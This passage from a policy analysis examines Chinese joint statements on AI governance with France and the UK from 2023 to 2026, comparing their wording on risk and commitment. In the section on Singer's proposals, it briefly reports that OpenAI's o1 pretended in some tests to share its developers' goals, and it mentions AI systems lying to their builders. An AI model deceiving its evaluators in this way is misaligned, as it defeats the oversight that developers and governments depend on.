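| Accepted | Northland's sentence, unchanged | R3 | C2 |
| Traded | Northland's sentence, plus "The two sides respect each other's sovereignty in governing AI and will run two training courses for developing countries next year" | R3 | C3 |
| Softened | "The two sides agree that AI should be safe and controllable, and will continue exchanges on its governance" | R1 | C2 |
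| Dropped | "The two sides will cooperate on AI capacity building on the basis of respect for sovereignty" | R0 | C2 |

The traded version has the highest commitment rating only because of the training courses. Northland got a warning and a yearly meeting, but neither government agreed to limit any AI model. Anyone reading a C3 rating therefore needs to check which sentence it is based on.

In the softened version, Northland's prime minister can tell parliament that "controllable" covers loss of control, while Beijing can read the word as referring to political control or domestic technology. If the two sides had instead written that AI must "always remain under human control", the text would have reached R2. Northland's diplomats might have seen that as a gain, although China has said the same on its own since October 2023. Of these outcomes, only the R3 sentence would go beyond what Beijing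 already says on its own about losing control of AI.

### Agreed language and the UN texts of 2024

Reusing agreed language, such as the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm, saves time, and a government that objects to wording it has already accepted has to explain what has changed. At the UN, reuse is a rule. Under *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), published by the UN training institute UNITAR, a delegation that updates an old resolution must start from the adopted text and mark every change. Bilateral negotiators have no such rule, but they can still point out that the other government voted for the wording at the UN, which is hard to answer.

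The most useful phrase of this kind for AI is "safe, secure and trustworthy". It appeared in the title of President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and the United States then put it into a draft UN General Assembly resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The first 55 sponsors, listed on 11 March, included France and the UK but not China, though governments could still add their names afterwards. The American representative said her country had engaged with more than 120 others on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March, so China at least did not block it.

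The resolution applies only to non-military AI. It defines the three adjectives with a list: human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy preserving, "sustainable development oriented" and responsible. Nothing in the list is about keeping control of a powerful system. Its most serious warning is that misuse or bad design could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", and a later paragraph promotes human oversight of automated decisions. The resolution therefore counts as R2.

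China led the next resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a Xinhua report, counted four rounds of consultations and more than 140 co-sponsors. The resolution reaffirms the March resolution and copies most of its definition word for word, but leaves out "privacy preserving", "sustainable development oriented" and "responsible". It adds "artificial intelligence for good for all". The title of China's capacity-building plan of late September 2024 includes a similar phrase, "for Good and for All".

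A government can use another's phrase for its own purposes. In one paragraph of the July resolution, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The last three adjectives are Washington's, while the demand for a non-discriminatory environment suits Beijing's complaints about American export controls. The resolution's only language on danger is "potential risks and challenges" (R1), which is weaker than what China had accepted in March, although a resolution about helping developing countries would naturally include less about risk.

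The third UN text, the Global Digital Compact, is a set of commitments on digital cooperation that governments adopted in September 2024. Campaigners also use agreed language. In April of that year Global Partners Digital (2024), a human rights organisation, asked the negotiators to build on the March resolution as "an important precedent". By the second revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact rev2*, the principles included "safe, secure and trustworthy emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence".

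The UN published the drafts, so readers can trace other changes in wording. The fifth objective in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, the first version, was to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Rev.1*, the objective was to "strengthen international governance" of them "for the benefit of humanity". This is milder because it leaves open who governs. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, says the text became increasingly vague over its revisions to win broad consensus.

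A government negotiating with Beijing can easily obtain the UN phrase, but the phrase conveys little about catastrophe. China and France used a version of it less than seven weeks after the March resolution. On its own, the phrase rates R1 at most, as does China's list of four qualities. A partner that wants a reference to catastrophic harm would do better to quote the Bletchley Declaration.

### Why a missing phrase proves little

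If Northland had never asked about loss of control, the two governments could have published exactly the same text as in the version where its sentence is dropped. The softened version could equally be Northland's own cautious first draft. A reader of the final text can't tell whether China refused or the partner wasn't interested, and these would lead to quite different conclusions about Beijing.

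Drafts become public late or selectively. Historians can read what the Americans and Chinese proposed in 1971 because the US government released its records. The 2019 and 2022 accounts reached the press because delegates chose to talk, and delegates are more likely to mention a dispute they won or an opponent who behaved badly. The archives on the AI texts since 2023 may stay closed for decades.

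The presence of a phrase is better evidence of a partner's influence than the absence of one, particularly if the phrase does not appear in China's earlier unilateral texts or in language already agreed elsewhere. Even then, China may have proposed the phrase or been about to use it anyway. An absence is informative only alongside other evidence, such as a leaked draft, a partner's public statement of what it wanted, or a later text between the same two governments that leaves out words from the earlier one.

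### What a non-binding text can do

Whether a joint statement is legally binding depends on what the governments intended, judged from its wording and circumstances, not on its title. In 1978 the International Court of Justice found that a joint communiqué between Greece and Turkey did not bind them to go to court, but said no rule prevents a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement. A political declaration on AI lacks the legal footing of a treaty, and even a treaty's standing can be disputed. The Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984 on Hong Kong is a treaty that both governments ratified and registered with the UN, but in 2017 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called it a historical document that no longer had practical significance. Britain disagreed.

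General Assembly resolutions are also recommendations, according to UNITAR's guidelines. In March 2024 the Assembly called on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. By the rule applied to Bletchley, this sentence is C1 because the governments called for the restraint without promising it, even though the wording resembles C3. China did not have to change anything after letting the text pass.

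Non-binding promises can have effects when they are specific. The EU and China concluded their investment agreement in principle on 30 December 2020, one day before the target date in their 2019 statement. The date may have helped, but Germany, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, also wanted the deal finished, and China had reason to settle before the Biden administration took office. The agreement never came into force. The European Parliament froze ratification in 2021 after China imposed sanctions on some of its members, and the 2019 statement gave neither side a legal remedy.

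## The China–France texts, 2023 to 2025

Emmanuel Macron visited China in April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit, and the two governments agreed a joint statement of 51 points, none of which mentions AI. The English text, the French Consulate in Hong Kong's *Joint statement by the French Republic and the People's Republic of China* (2023), mentions 160 Airbus aircraft, plastic pollution and the protected names of Burgundy wines. The presidents came closest to AI in point 16, where they agreed to continue their dialogue on cyber issues, and in point 17, where France promised fair treatment of Chinese companies' applications for 5G licences. The statement rates R0 and C0 on AI. The gap isn't surprising, since ChatGPT had been released only four months earlier.

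Thirteen months later, the presidents issued a declaration on AI and presented it as building on the 2023 statement, although that statement contained no AI policy. The declaration did reuse some of its phrases on culture and sovereignty.

### The declaration of May 2024

Xi Jinping visited France from 5 to 7 May 2024 for the 60th anniversary of diplomatic relations. AI was not the main topic. Corbet (2024), in *China President Xi’s European charm offensive turns to trade and ‘fair competition’*, reported for the Associated Press that trade disputes and Ukraine would be the focus. The two countries issued four joint statements, on AI, the Middle East, biodiversity and agriculture.

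The French Foreign Ministry lists the joint declaration on AI in English as "Artificial intelligence and governance of global issues", while the Chinese title ends in "global governance" (全球治理), a fixed term in Chinese diplomacy that can also cover who has a say in international institutions.

The English press reports are incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) omits the Bletchley Declaration, the summit invitations and the points on culture and work. CGTN (2024), the English-language state broadcaster, reported that the presidents wanted "human-centered" AI and "transparent" governance frameworks, but neither idea is in the Chinese text.

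That text has ten points. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs agreed on it with the French side, and a Shanghai broadcaster reprinted it in full. The French version is equally official, so the Chinese wording shows only what Beijing accepted in Chinese.

| Point | What the two governments agreed | Closest earlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promote the development and safety of AI through suitable international governance | China's formula on development and security, without "equal weight" |
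| 2 | Take "effective measures" against "potential and existing" risks | Neither side's in particular |
| 3 | Discuss flexible governance that protects personal data, users and people whose works AI uses | European data protection, French concern for authors |
| 4 | Promote safe, reliable and trustworthy systems and "AI for good", building on UN work | The UN resolution of March 2024, China's 2023 initiative |
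| 5 | Cooperate for international security, respecting sovereignty and fundamental rights | Bletchley, China on sovereignty, Europe on fundamental rights |
| 6 | Welcome the Bletchley Declaration and exchange summit invitations | Bletchley, by name |
| 7 | Help countries, especially developing ones, to deal with cyber threats | UN texts on how states should behave in cyberspace |
| 8 | Use AI for the public good and raise developing countries' AI capacity | China's 2023 initiative |
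| 9 | Protect languages and cultures online | The Franco-Chinese statement of April 2023 |
| 10 | Consider the effects of AI on work | Probably French |

### Risks and measures

Point 2 sounds like the strongest commitment. The two governments recognise the "potential and existing risks" of AI (潜在和实存风险) and are committed to "effective measures" (有效措施) against them. Xinhua translated the first phrase as "potential and actual", and Digital Watch paraphrased it as "current and future". The phrase is convenient because it satisfies both people who worry about present harms, such as discrimination, and those who worry about future systems. It does not refer to existential risk, for which Chinese has other terms.

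The governments don't specify the risks or the measures. A government could keep the promise by tightening its privacy rules for chatbots or by testing whether models could help with biological weapons. The sentence doesn't require any body to act by a set date, so it rates C2, like the Bletchley promise to support a research network.

In point 1 the governments call it crucial to promote AI's "development and safety" (开发与安全). This resembles Foreign Minister Wang Yi's call two months earlier for equal emphasis on development and security, when he added that "brakes should be checked before setting off", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). But the joint text omits the word for "equal weight" (并重), and its word for development, 开发, refers to building a technology, while the usual 发展 also covers national and economic development. The word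 安全 (*anquan*) appears as "safety" in Agence Europe's *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) and as "security" in Xinhua.

### Data, authors and languages

The clearest sign of French drafting is in point 3. The governments agree to deepen their discussions on international governance, which should be flexible enough for a fast-changing technology and protect personal data and users' rights. It should also protect "users whose works AI uses" (作品被人工智能使用的用户), an odd way to describe authors in Chinese. Xinhua's English version is odder, referring to "users mobilizing AI or whose productions are mobilized by AI". *Mobiliser* is ordinary French for making use of something, so Xinhua was probably working from a French sentence or from an English version prepared by the French side. That doesn't prove that France proposed the clause, but the strange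 use of "users" in the Chinese also suggests that it did.

Either side could have proposed the term "flexibility". Xinhua's wording is friendlier to industry than the Chinese text, saying that governance should allow flexibility "to facilitate the development" of the technology. The Chinese text makes flexibility and the protection of rights two requirements of the same governance, and does not present flexibility as a way to speed up development.

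Point 9 is also recognisably French. The two governments accept that fast progress in AI makes it harder to protect cultural and linguistic diversity, and they want online content to be accessible, visible and "discoverable" (可发现). Cultural officials in France and Québec use "discoverability" to refer to making French-language works easy to find online. China had already agreed in April 2023 to protect "the diversity of cultural expressions", so this point committed it to little that was new. In point 10 the governments promise to think critically about AI's effects on work and to guard against risks to workers. France later made the future of work one of the priorities of its own AI summit.

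### Sovereignty, rights and the United Nations

In point 5 the governments describe AI's opportunities, risks and challenges as global, much as the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration called many AI risks "inherently international". They then call for cooperation to ensure international security and stability and "respect for sovereignty and fundamental rights" (尊重主权和基本权利). Sovereignty is a theme of China's initiative, but its nearest phrase on rights is 尊重人类权益, respect for the rights and interests of humanity. "Fundamental rights" is the European Union's term for the rights in its own charter. The two sides seem to have put their preferred terms side by side, without specifying what happens when a government cites its sovereignty to reject criticism of its record on rights.

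In point 4 the governments promise to rely on work at the UN and give two existing examples: the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. In its 2023 initiative, China had also supported discussions on a new UN institution to govern AI, which point 4 does not mention.

The governments also want interoperability (互操作性) between different governance frameworks and initiatives, meaning that these should work alongside each other. In its own earlier initiative, China had asked for frameworks and standards with broad consensus. Interoperability suits France better, because it lets the EU, which was then finishing its AI Act, keep its own rules as long as they fit with other countries'. It also suits Beijing, which doesn't want to adopt European rules.

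Point 4 also includes the principle of "AI for good", which the Chinese text gives in both Chinese and English, as 智能向善(AI for good). The initiative uses the same four characters in almost the same sentence. China may have got its own phrase into the joint text, though "AI for Good" is also the name of a long-running UN conference.

Point 7 reads as if cyber diplomacy officials wrote it. The governments place their work on AI within the UN framework for responsible state behaviour in the use of information technology, and agree to help countries strengthen their capabilities against "all types of cyber threats" (Xinhua's translation), including those related to AI. In point 8 they say that every state's use of AI must comply with the UN Charter and that AI should serve sustainable development, climate protection, farming, education and health. China's initiative has a shorter version of this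 list. The two governments also want to close the "digital divide" (数字鸿沟), whereas the initiative refers to an "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟).

### Frontier models, loss of control and catastrophic harm

None of the three appears in the Chinese text, and the French version is very unlikely to contain a warning about any of them.

The declaration is also weaker than what China had already published alone. It omits the statement that AI should always remain under human control and the initiative's line about terrorists and criminal groups. It doesn't mention military AI either, although the initiative asks states, and major powers in particular, to be "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) with it.

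Beijing probably didn't refuse the sentence on human control, because Xi had announced it in his own initiative less than seven months earlier. It seems likelier that France didn't ask for it or that neither side thought it worth including. The joint text also omits "human-centred", and something similar must have happened there, since China's initiative has the idea (以人为本) and France used the phrase that September in a declaration with Canada.

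The only link to catastrophic harm is in point 6, where the governments welcome international efforts "for the development and safety of AI applications", including the Bletchley Declaration. They welcomed the declaration as an effort and repeated none of its content, which doesn't necessarily endorse its sentence on "catastrophic" harm. China had also already signed the declaration. The reference keeps Bletchley in agreed language that a later partner could use, but it doesn't raise the rating.

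The declaration is rated at the low end of R2 because of its rules on protecting personal data and defending against AI-related cyber threats, which both concern ordinary harms. Judged only on the gravest dangers, it would be R1, since it refers to nothing worse than "risks" and "challenges".

The text rates C2 on commitment. Its most precise promise is in point 6, where China says it is willing to take part in France's 2025 AI summit and the preparations for it. China also invites France to its 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese text doesn't record whether France accepted.

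### Three adjectives in several languages

The governments commit in point 4 to AI systems that are 安全、可靠和可信, literally safe (or secure), reliable and trustworthy. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) translates this as "secure, reliable, and trustworthy". Xinhua's "safe, secure, and reliable" omits "trustworthy", so someone comparing only the English might think the two state media outlets disagreed on whether China had promised trustworthy AI.

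The translations were probably made from different languages. If Xinhua worked from a French sentence, "reliable" may come from *fiable*, which can mean both reliable and trustworthy. French, like English, has separate adjectives for safe (*sûr*) and secure (*sécurisé*), but the Chinese *anquan* covers both. The middle word in Chinese is therefore 可靠 (reliable), as it later was in Xi's speech of July 2026. A European reader may take "secure" as a promise to protect AI systems from theft and attack, while a Chinese reader sees a promise that they will work properly.

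The French wording of the February 2025 Paris summit statement, republished by the Gendarmerie nationale (France's military police force), makes all three ideas explicit: AI should be "sûre, sécurisée et digne de confiance". This is the UN's phrase from March 2024, "safe, secure and trustworthy". France also used it with an ally, Canada, in September 2024, when the two countries promised to work on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as part of an approach based on "shared values" (Government of Canada, 2024). With China, France used a version of the same three adjectives but did not mention shared values.

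Of the four qualities in China's initiative, the declaration with France keeps "safe" and "reliable", drops "controllable" and "fair", and adds "trustworthy". Dropping "controllable" may have suited the French, given the word's possible political meaning, but it also removed the Chinese term closest to human control.

Two months after the joint statement with France, the Shanghai Declaration went back to the original four terms. The resolution that China led at the UN in the same week used "safe, secure and trustworthy". Beijing seems to use one wording in texts that other governments have to accept and another in its own.

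### The Paris summit, February 2025

As China had promised, it sent a representative to the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), reported that China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement. The United States did not sign, and neither did Britain, which had drafted the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm.

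The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". China had already accepted most of these words, including respect for human rights, in the UN resolution of March 2024. In the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and support the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. The text also covers innovation, market concentration and the future of work. It does not repeat Bletchley's warning. The most specific danger it mentions is harm to information integrity, and a footnote limits the whole statement to civilian uses. The statement rates R2, again at the low end, and C2.

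There is one sign that China moved towards a French position, though not on AI risk. In the opening of the May 2024 declaration, China promised only to "study carefully" (认真研究) the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a French-led text on financing for development and climate. Nine months later, it signed a summit statement whose priorities were set "in line with" the pact. This was a small step, since some 60 others also signed and the phrase creates no financial obligation. But France had named the pact in a bilateral text before China accepted it in a multilateral one, and a partner could try the same sequence with a phrase about loss of control.

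According to news summaries, Zhang's own speech contained no such language. Zhang said China was willing to work with others to "safeguard security" and build "a community with a shared future for mankind".

### The joint statement of December 2025

Macron returned to China from 3 to 5 December 2025. The *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about global governance. The presidents cite the AI declaration of 7 May 2024 among the texts they are building on, but none of the statement's five points mentions AI. The points deal with the UN, trade, the world economy and the groups of leading economies that the two countries were about to chair. The statement rates R0 and C0 on AI.

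In point 3, France "attaches importance to and appreciates" China's Global Governance Initiative. Xi put forward this initiative in September 2025, and it concerns the international system in general, unlike the similarly named Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. France did not name the AI initiative in the 2024 declaration, where the only such text it welcomed by name was Bletchley, so it has praised one Chinese initiative without endorsing the one on AI. "Appreciates" is also weaker than "supports". China uses the same words in point 5 about France's efforts as chair of the G7, so the two countries seem to be exchanging compliments.

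Six days before Macron arrived, China published its white paper on arms control, which warned about AI and dual-use chemicals. China therefore already had R3 wording written for an international audience, and none of it appears in the statement with France. But the presidents' statement was about UN reform and economic imbalances, and there is no public evidence that France asked for a sentence on AI.

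### Agreement on ethics and safety, or a diplomatic gesture?

Zeng Yi is the best-placed defender of the first reading because he took part in forming the declaration. He told the Global Times that it reflects the two countries' alignment on ethics, safety, security and governance "at a fundamental level". He thought they could now share solutions to common risks, and the newspaper gives privacy breaches and the lack of an effective ethical framework as examples. Zeng has also worked on much larger dangers, including in the 2025 report that mentions "even human survival", but the article gives no indication that he thought the declaration covered them.

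Other experts in the same article valued the declaration for its effect on third parties. Liu Baocheng of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing said it gave the world an image of responsible major powers. He also linked Franco-Chinese cooperation to resisting American attempts to dominate the rules on AI. Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications hoped the declaration would draw in the rest of Europe. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) took a harsher view of the visit as a whole, describing it as an attempt by Xi to undermine cooperation between the EU and the US. PISM wasn't judging the AI text specifically, and France had its own reasons to welcome Xi, such as Chinese investment and his influence on Russia.

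Trivium China's *Safe AI in the City of Lights* (2024), by a research firm that follows Chinese policy, explains the declaration less dramatically, as part of a run of Chinese cooperation on AI governance that began with Bletchley. On that view, France was one willing partner among several. Beijing also had a commercial interest in AI. In a text dated Paris, 6 May, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) listed AI with green energy and bio-medicine as a field for more economic cooperation.

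The wording supports Zeng on ordinary harms. The two governments agreed on personal data, authors, languages and cyber threats, and some of those clauses are more French than Chinese. The second reading fits better on the gravest dangers, since the governments agreed to less than China had already said on its own and set up no regular meeting or joint project that might have gone further. Liu Baocheng himself thought that research institutions and businesses would have to take part before the declaration could be called implemented. Nineteen months after the declaration, the presidents cited it in their statement on global governance but mentioned no work done under it.

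## The China–UK texts, 2025 and 2026

Nothing the British and Chinese governments agreed and published in 2025 or the first half of 2026 warns of catastrophic risk from AI. The strongest wording is a reference to "the risks of AI" in a document mostly about finance. Britain should be the partner best placed to get stronger wording from Beijing, since its government circulated the first known draft of the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

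### Singer's case for a rare opening

In October 2024, as David Lammy, then foreign secretary, began a visit to Beijing and Shanghai, Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, published *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*. Singer (2024) argued that frontier AI safety was one of the few subjects on which the two countries' security interests coincided. He accepted that rivalry makes most cooperation on AI difficult and often unwise, but argued that no government wants a terrorist to get help with a biological weapon, or an AI system inside critical infrastructure to lie to the people who built it. He gave the example of OpenAI's o1, then a month old, which had shown "medium-level risks" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had pretended in some tests to share its developers' goals.

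Singer also thought Beijing was ready to talk. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures against losing human control of AI. The Communist Party had linked AI safety oversight to national security at its 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting that set long-term policy. Britain had invited China to Bletchley when doing so was politically awkward, and Singer saw Britain as a possible bridge between Beijing and Washington.

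This evidence shows that Chinese leaders were worried about AI, but not that they were willing to write about it with a foreign government. Singer could have noted that China's own diplomatic texts of 2024 were weaker on human control than its 2023 initiative.

His proposals came from a statement by leading Chinese and Western scientists:

- **Emergency preparedness:** agreements that let national AI safety authorities convene quickly, with a minimum set of preparations in each country.
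- **Safety assurance:** a framework under which models that show certain levels of risk are no longer developed or deployed.
- **Verification research:** public money for independent work on how to check a developer's safety claims, for instance through outside auditors.

Singer picked these three because they were unlikely to improve China's offensive capabilities or reveal what British or other Western models could do. He warned that some technical exchanges on safety could make Chinese models more capable, and he objected to Chinese rules that require AI output to reflect "core socialist values". A government that promised any of the three in specific terms would reach C3.

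### One paragraph out of sixty-nine

Rachel Reeves, the British finance minister, and Vice Premier He Lifeng concluded an Economic and Financial Dialogue in Beijing on 11 January 2025. The UK government published the results in 69 numbered paragraphs. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) posted an English version three days later, with the same paragraph on AI. Each side published its own copy, as with an outcome list, but the document can reasonably be treated as a joint text because the wording matches.

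In paragraph 51, the two governments acknowledge that fast progress in AI can help their economies and societies, and promise to keep "a channel of communication on AI". They also welcome the AI Safety Summits and the World AI Conference for their contribution to "seizing opportunities and addressing the risks of AI".

The paragraph rates R1 because it does not specify the risks, and C2 because it includes a channel of communication. The word "safety" appears only in the name of the summits. The paragraph pairs the summit series, which Britain started, with China's annual conference in Shanghai. This looks like an exchange of compliments, much like the invitations that France and China had exchanged eight months earlier. China's statement with France mentioned the Bletchley Declaration by name, but this one refers only to the summit series, even though Britain hosted the Bletchley summit.

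The paragraph is in a section on macroeconomic policy, after a paragraph on a centre for development finance. The British negotiators may have been focused on other issues. In a fact sheet published the same day, *2025 UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue* (2025), the UK government valued the results at £600 million and said it had raised Ukraine, human rights and the need to speak candidly about security.

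A month later Wang Yi and Lammy held the tenth UK–China Strategic Dialogue in London. CGTN's *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025), which relies partly on the Chinese Foreign Ministry, reported an agreement to strengthen cooperation in several fields, including AI and cybersecurity. It included no language on AI's dangers. Free Malaysia Today's *China ready to continue improving ties, deepen cooperation with UK* (2025) cited the Chinese readout for the agreement on AI. Lammy's summary in the same article covers international security, Ukraine and the Middle East.

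Wang came a little closer to the subject elsewhere in London. According to *Wang Yi*, published by Friends of Socialist China, a website sympathetic to Beijing, he listed AI with climate change and green development among "key areas concerning the future of humanity". The phrase echoes the opening of China's 2023 initiative and doesn't name a harm either. Based on the Chinese account, the Strategic Dialogue rates R0 and C2.

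### The AI dialogue of 20 May 2025

The promised channel led to a meeting within about four months. Officials held the first intergovernmental China–UK dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its readout just before midnight that day.

Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the state planning commission, the science and industry ministries, and the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees the committee behind China's strongest warnings about AI. Chris Jones, a director responsible for international science and technology at the British Foreign Office, led the UK delegation. It included officials from the Cabinet Office, the business department, the embassy, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the AI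 Security Institute. The readout doesn't mention the institute, but both delegations included departments whose agencies had studied loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons.

Putting an arms control official in charge suggests Beijing saw the talks as partly about security. By July 2026 Sun was Coordinator for AI Affairs at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press* (2026). This gives some support to the guess that arms control diplomats write China's AI drafts.

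The readout has only three sentences on substance. In the first, the ministry reported that the two sides exchanged views on AI's "opportunities and challenges" and on each country's policies. In the second, it said both sides supported exchanges and practical cooperation to promote the "sound, safe, and orderly development" of AI. In the third, it said they agreed to keep communicating about global AI governance, advance the UN's Global Digital Compact, help developing countries build capacity, and ensure that AI develops "for the good and for the benefit of all".

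Nearly all of this language could come from a Chinese unilateral text. "Safe" presumably translates *anquan*. Capacity building and AI for good are regular Chinese themes, though Britain had no obvious reason to object to either. The readout rates R1 because "challenges" is the closest the ministry came to naming a danger, and C2 because of the promise to keep talking.

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025), noted soon afterwards that the UK government had released no readout. The government appears not to have released one since. Concordia AI thought frontier safety might have been on the agenda, given Britain's interest in it, but could not confirm this.

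### What one government's account can show

A one-sided readout is good evidence that a meeting took place and of who attended, because the other government could easily correct a mistake. It also shows what Beijing was willing to be seen agreeing to. A statement by the ministry that both sides had discussed the loss of control over AI would have put China's interest in the subject on record, even without a British signature.

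The readout can't show that Jones accepted the phrase "sound, safe, and orderly development". The ministry wrote "both sides expressed support", but this is its own summary, and Britain's silence doesn't mean it agreed. Governments often let imprecise accounts pass because correcting them publicly isn't worth the trouble. The readout also can't show how the time was spent. Officials could have talked for three hours about biological weapons and ten minutes about developing countries, and the ministry could still have published these three sentences.

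Because there is no British account, Beijing's version is now the only official record. It contains no agreed language on frontier risk that British officials could later quote to Beijing.

### No AI in the science statement or the British readouts

The next joint text came from the Joint Commission on science and technology, which Vice-Minister Chen Jiachang and the British science minister, Lord Vallance, chaired in Beijing on 11 November 2025. The UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025) does not mention AI and rates R0 and C0.

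The two ministers agreed that joint research should focus on climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture and food. Each side can still exclude sub-sectors of these fields on national security grounds. The ministers also wanted research to be "secure and reciprocal", and earlier workshops had covered each country's rules on data and intellectual property. Both governments appear to have removed subjects that worried them, so the omission of AI seems unlikely to be an oversight, though the statement doesn't record whether anyone had proposed it.

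Keir Starmer visited China from 28 to 31 January 2026, and his office published short accounts of his main meetings. The UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026) covers the partnership, growth and the nearly 60 businesses and cultural organisations that travelled with him. It says Starmer "raised areas of concern" but does not name them. The UK government's *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026) mentions services, climate change and Starmer's "unequivocal commitment to the UK's national security". Neither account mentions AI, so both rate R0 and C0.

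This applies only to the two British readouts. A Chinese readout might well list AI as a field of cooperation, as others have before and since. But the British government wrote these two alone, so China could not have removed a sentence on AI safety from them.

The visit had concrete results in areas other than AI. Dialogue Earth's *What London's Climate Week revealed about UK-China green finance work* lists a climate and nature partnership, a first meeting of a financial working group, and another Economic and Financial Dialogue by the end of 2026. After the financial officials met, the two governments issued an agreed account of the meeting, the *First UK-China Financial Working Group joint readout* (UK government). London and Beijing can therefore write a joint account of a technical meeting when they want to, but they published none for the AI dialogue.

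### A doubtful second dialogue, and Cooper in Beijing

There may have been a second AI dialogue in 2026. *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, is dated 20 May 2026. It describes a meeting in Beijing that Sun and Jones chaired, with officials from the same departments as in 2025. The 2025 meeting took place on the same calendar date, and MLex gives Jones the same title as CGTN's *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun, 2025). The entry may be the 2025 statement with a wrong date, although MLex places the meeting on a Wednesday, which is correct for 2026, and the two countries could have met on the same date in both years. Without a second source, it shouldn't count as a separate text. The MLex summary has no stronger wording than the 2025 statement.

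The visit two weeks later by Yvette Cooper, Lammy's successor, is much better documented, and it offers a rare chance to check Chinese readouts against what the British side said.

Cooper met Wang Yi and Vice President Han Zheng on 2 June 2026. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), AI appears once, in a list of fields where Cooper said Britain was willing to deepen cooperation. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *Han Zheng Meets with UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026) has a similar list for her meeting with Han, with AI between trade and green development. Neither text mentions safety.

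Cooper, however, told reporters that she had raised AI safety with both Wang and Han, according to Newswav's *Yvette Cooper says she raised Jimmy Lai case during China trip*. She wanted "global standards on AI security and safety" with a role for the UN, and compared these to international nuclear standards, on which Britain and China had worked together despite their differences.

Even the British government's written account, *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India to bolster*, is vaguer than this. It mentions Cooper's push for AI safety standards in the paragraph on Shenzhen, where she met technology companies, not the one on Wang and Han. A Chinese state outlet's report, *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* (2026), stressed the commercial side of that stop. In it, she tells a business group about discussions on "the potential for AI".

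The minister was facing criticism at home and had reason to emphasise what she raised, so her account isn't neutral either. If her account is accurate, two Chinese readouts on the same day left out a safety issue that she had raised with both hosts. The May 2025 readout, which covered a whole meeting of officials in three sentences, could easily have left out the same issue.

Beijing's omission of Cooper's request is a little puzzling, because including it would have required little compromise. China has supported work on AI governance at the UN since 2023, and a call for UN standards is closer to its position than to Washington's. The simplest explanation may be that Chinese readouts tend to report visitors' offers but not their requests.

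### What became of Singer's proposals

Emergency preparedness came closest to being taken up. The channel promised in January 2025 and the meeting in May brought together officials who might need to phone each other in a crisis. But the published texts include no contact point, no duty to warn the other side and no list of events that would trigger a call. China had no objection in principle to such a system, since two months after the May meeting it called on governments, in its own action plan, to share threat information and develop emergency responses.

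The texts contain nothing on a safety assurance framework. Several days before the May dialogue, Zheng Zeguang, China's ambassador in London, spoke of the need for risk testing and assessment, AI Safety in China reported. This has been standard Chinese wording since 2023. Singer's framework would have gone further by stopping any model that failed the test.

The Joint Commission was the obvious body to handle verification research, but its list of fields did not include AI. There is no public sign that the two governments are funding such research through universities or laboratories, though they could be doing so without announcing it.

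Singer was advising British ministers, and there's no public evidence that they put his proposals to the Chinese side, so none of this proves that Beijing rejected them.

### Where each side draws the line on security

In the same speech, Zheng warned that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security" in ways that could obstruct scientific cooperation. He was repeating government policy set out in China's first white paper on national security, published on 12 May 2025. But according to AI Safety in China, the white paper also includes AI among more than 20 domains in Beijing's own broad concept of security, so the objection is to how other countries define national security.

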